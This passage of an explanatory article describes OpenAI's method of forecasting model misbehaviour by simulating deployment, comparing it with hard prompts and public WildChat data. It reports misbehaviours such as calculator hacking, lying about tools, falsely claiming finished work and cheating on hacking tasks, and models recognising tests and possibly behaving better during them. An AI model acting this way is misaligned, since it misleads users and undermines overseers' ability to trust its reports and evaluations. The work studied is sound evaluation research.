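The simulation gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories with hard prompts. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.047, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers corrected a mistake after seeing the results. The mistake had made the forecasts from the hard prompts worse, and before the correction the simulation had given the better estimate in eight categories. The researchers advise against treating the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

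The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The preregistered measure penalises a forecast p according to how improbable it makes the observed result. If the grader flags K of N replies,

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average penalty, which common misbehaviours affect most, was slightly higher. It did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and without fabricated facts it would have had the lower average. The researchers had first miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error turned a small advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage, although neither was statistically significant.

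Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so assuming no change often worked well. The simulation's estimate was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Developers mostly want warning of large changes, so the result for those 11 matters more in practice, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

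Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. The typical error is more informative. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

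### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. However, the method would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found it.

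A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations change after the release, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4:

- The difference between this second simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates shows the error from unrealistic conditions, since the model and the conversations are the same.
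- The difference between the two simulations shows the error from using older conversations, since the model and the simulated conditions are the same.

Most of the largest errors came from unrealistic conditions. With perfect conditions, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from ChatGPT's own software. They have since fixed it. In July, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of only 1.2.

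Older conversations caused smaller errors, but the choice of weeks still mattered. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. This is a reason to sample the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also adjusted its models while they were in use, which may explain some of the variation.

Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other computers, and letting an untested model run them could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For tests based on its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original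 session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

OpenAI later used this version to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. On very difficult hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra did so in none. Astra did better on both tests, but someone who saw only the hacking results might have concluded that the problem had disappeared.

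### Why the hard prompts made poor forecasts

The hard prompts were a poor guide to how often GPT-5.4 would give bad replies in real use, although Williams and colleagues had expected them to be a strong competitor because they come from real conversations. GPT-5.4 gave bad replies to 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, over 1,200 times the real rate of 13.7 per 100,000. For sexual content it failed 6.7% of the hard prompts, about 60 times the real rate, so no single conversion factor would fit both categories. The ranking of the two categories was also wrong, since bad replies involving sexual content were eight times as common in real use as those involving graphic violence.

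This is to be expected of a set chosen for past failures. Its mix of situations differs greatly from that of ordinary use, and Sun and colleagues' bound on score distortion allows larger errors as that difference grows. A new model may also do well on prompts that earlier models failed but make mistakes elsewhere. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate had barely fallen.

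The conversion was fragile because it relied on a line fitted to only three earlier models. For extremism, all three had the same perfect score, so it was impossible to estimate how the rate changed with the score. A larger set of hard prompts, or one renewed more often, might have produced better forecasts. The comparison is therefore evidence against OpenAI's particular set as a forecasting tool, and weaker evidence against hard prompts in general.

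Models can also recognise many handmade tests as tests, and may behave better when they do. When asked to tell real conversations from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests included exam questions and standard coding tasks, which are easy to recognise by their format, and a model that can identify a test when asked will not necessarily behave differently during one. Test recognition probably doesn't explain why the hard prompts predicted behaviour after release poorly, because those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that its tests of that kind do not have this problem.

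### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample of conversations is of little use for finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would still produce about 100 such failures daily. OpenAI says its simulation can measure failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it continues to use hard prompts and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

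Hard prompts also make it easy to check whether a model still makes known mistakes. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said it would work particularly on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, two areas where the standard GPT-5 model had done significantly worse than GPT-4o on the hard set. A few dozen prompts were enough to identify areas to investigate, but not to estimate how many users would be affected.

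Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to reflect their true share. A translation test can do the same with difficult texts. This would reveal rarer failures while still estimating how common they are. It would still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, because the old conversations would contain no requests for it.

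OpenAI now publishes both kinds of result, and they sometimes disagree. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while the score on the hard prompts improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. The hard prompts showed the largest decline on gore, but the simulation found no significant change there. Its only other significant change was a fall in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI's lenient significance test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance, so the predicted rise in sexual content might not be real.

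### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

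For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful given that the conversations are two or three years old, but a developer could not rely on it to compare two similar models.

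WildChat was much less accurate for misbehaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. In a wider comparison of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample included few situations in which a model could misreport a long task.

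Outsiders also usually cannot read the private reasoning that a model writes before it replies. In the three-model study, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without this reasoning. The difference was not statistically significant, but some kinds of dishonesty, such as hiding uncertainty, are harder to detect from the reply alone.

Another result is more favourable to hard tests. Sheahan and Carroll used a model to judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. A test built from extreme situations can rank models almost exactly as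 ordinary conversations do, at least when the models differ a good deal. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the same underlying qualities may matter in both settings, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts.

### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI developed Deployment Simulation, tested it on its own models, and measured the outcome with its own grader. Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable, but the forecasts predict only the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses some kind of abuse, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. Preregistration and the published corrections, some of which were unfavourable to the method, make the results more credible than those of an ordinary company evaluation.

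When OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to prioritise such checks for later cards.

Independent replication is difficult because checking a forecast requires the rate in real use, which only the company that runs the chatbot can measure. Anyone with access to the models can still repeat the WildChat simulation and compare forecasts between companies. An auditor could check the forecasts without publishing any private conversations, but would need the forecasts before a release, access afterwards to a random sample of conversations with identifiers removed, and human graders to check some of the automatic verdicts.
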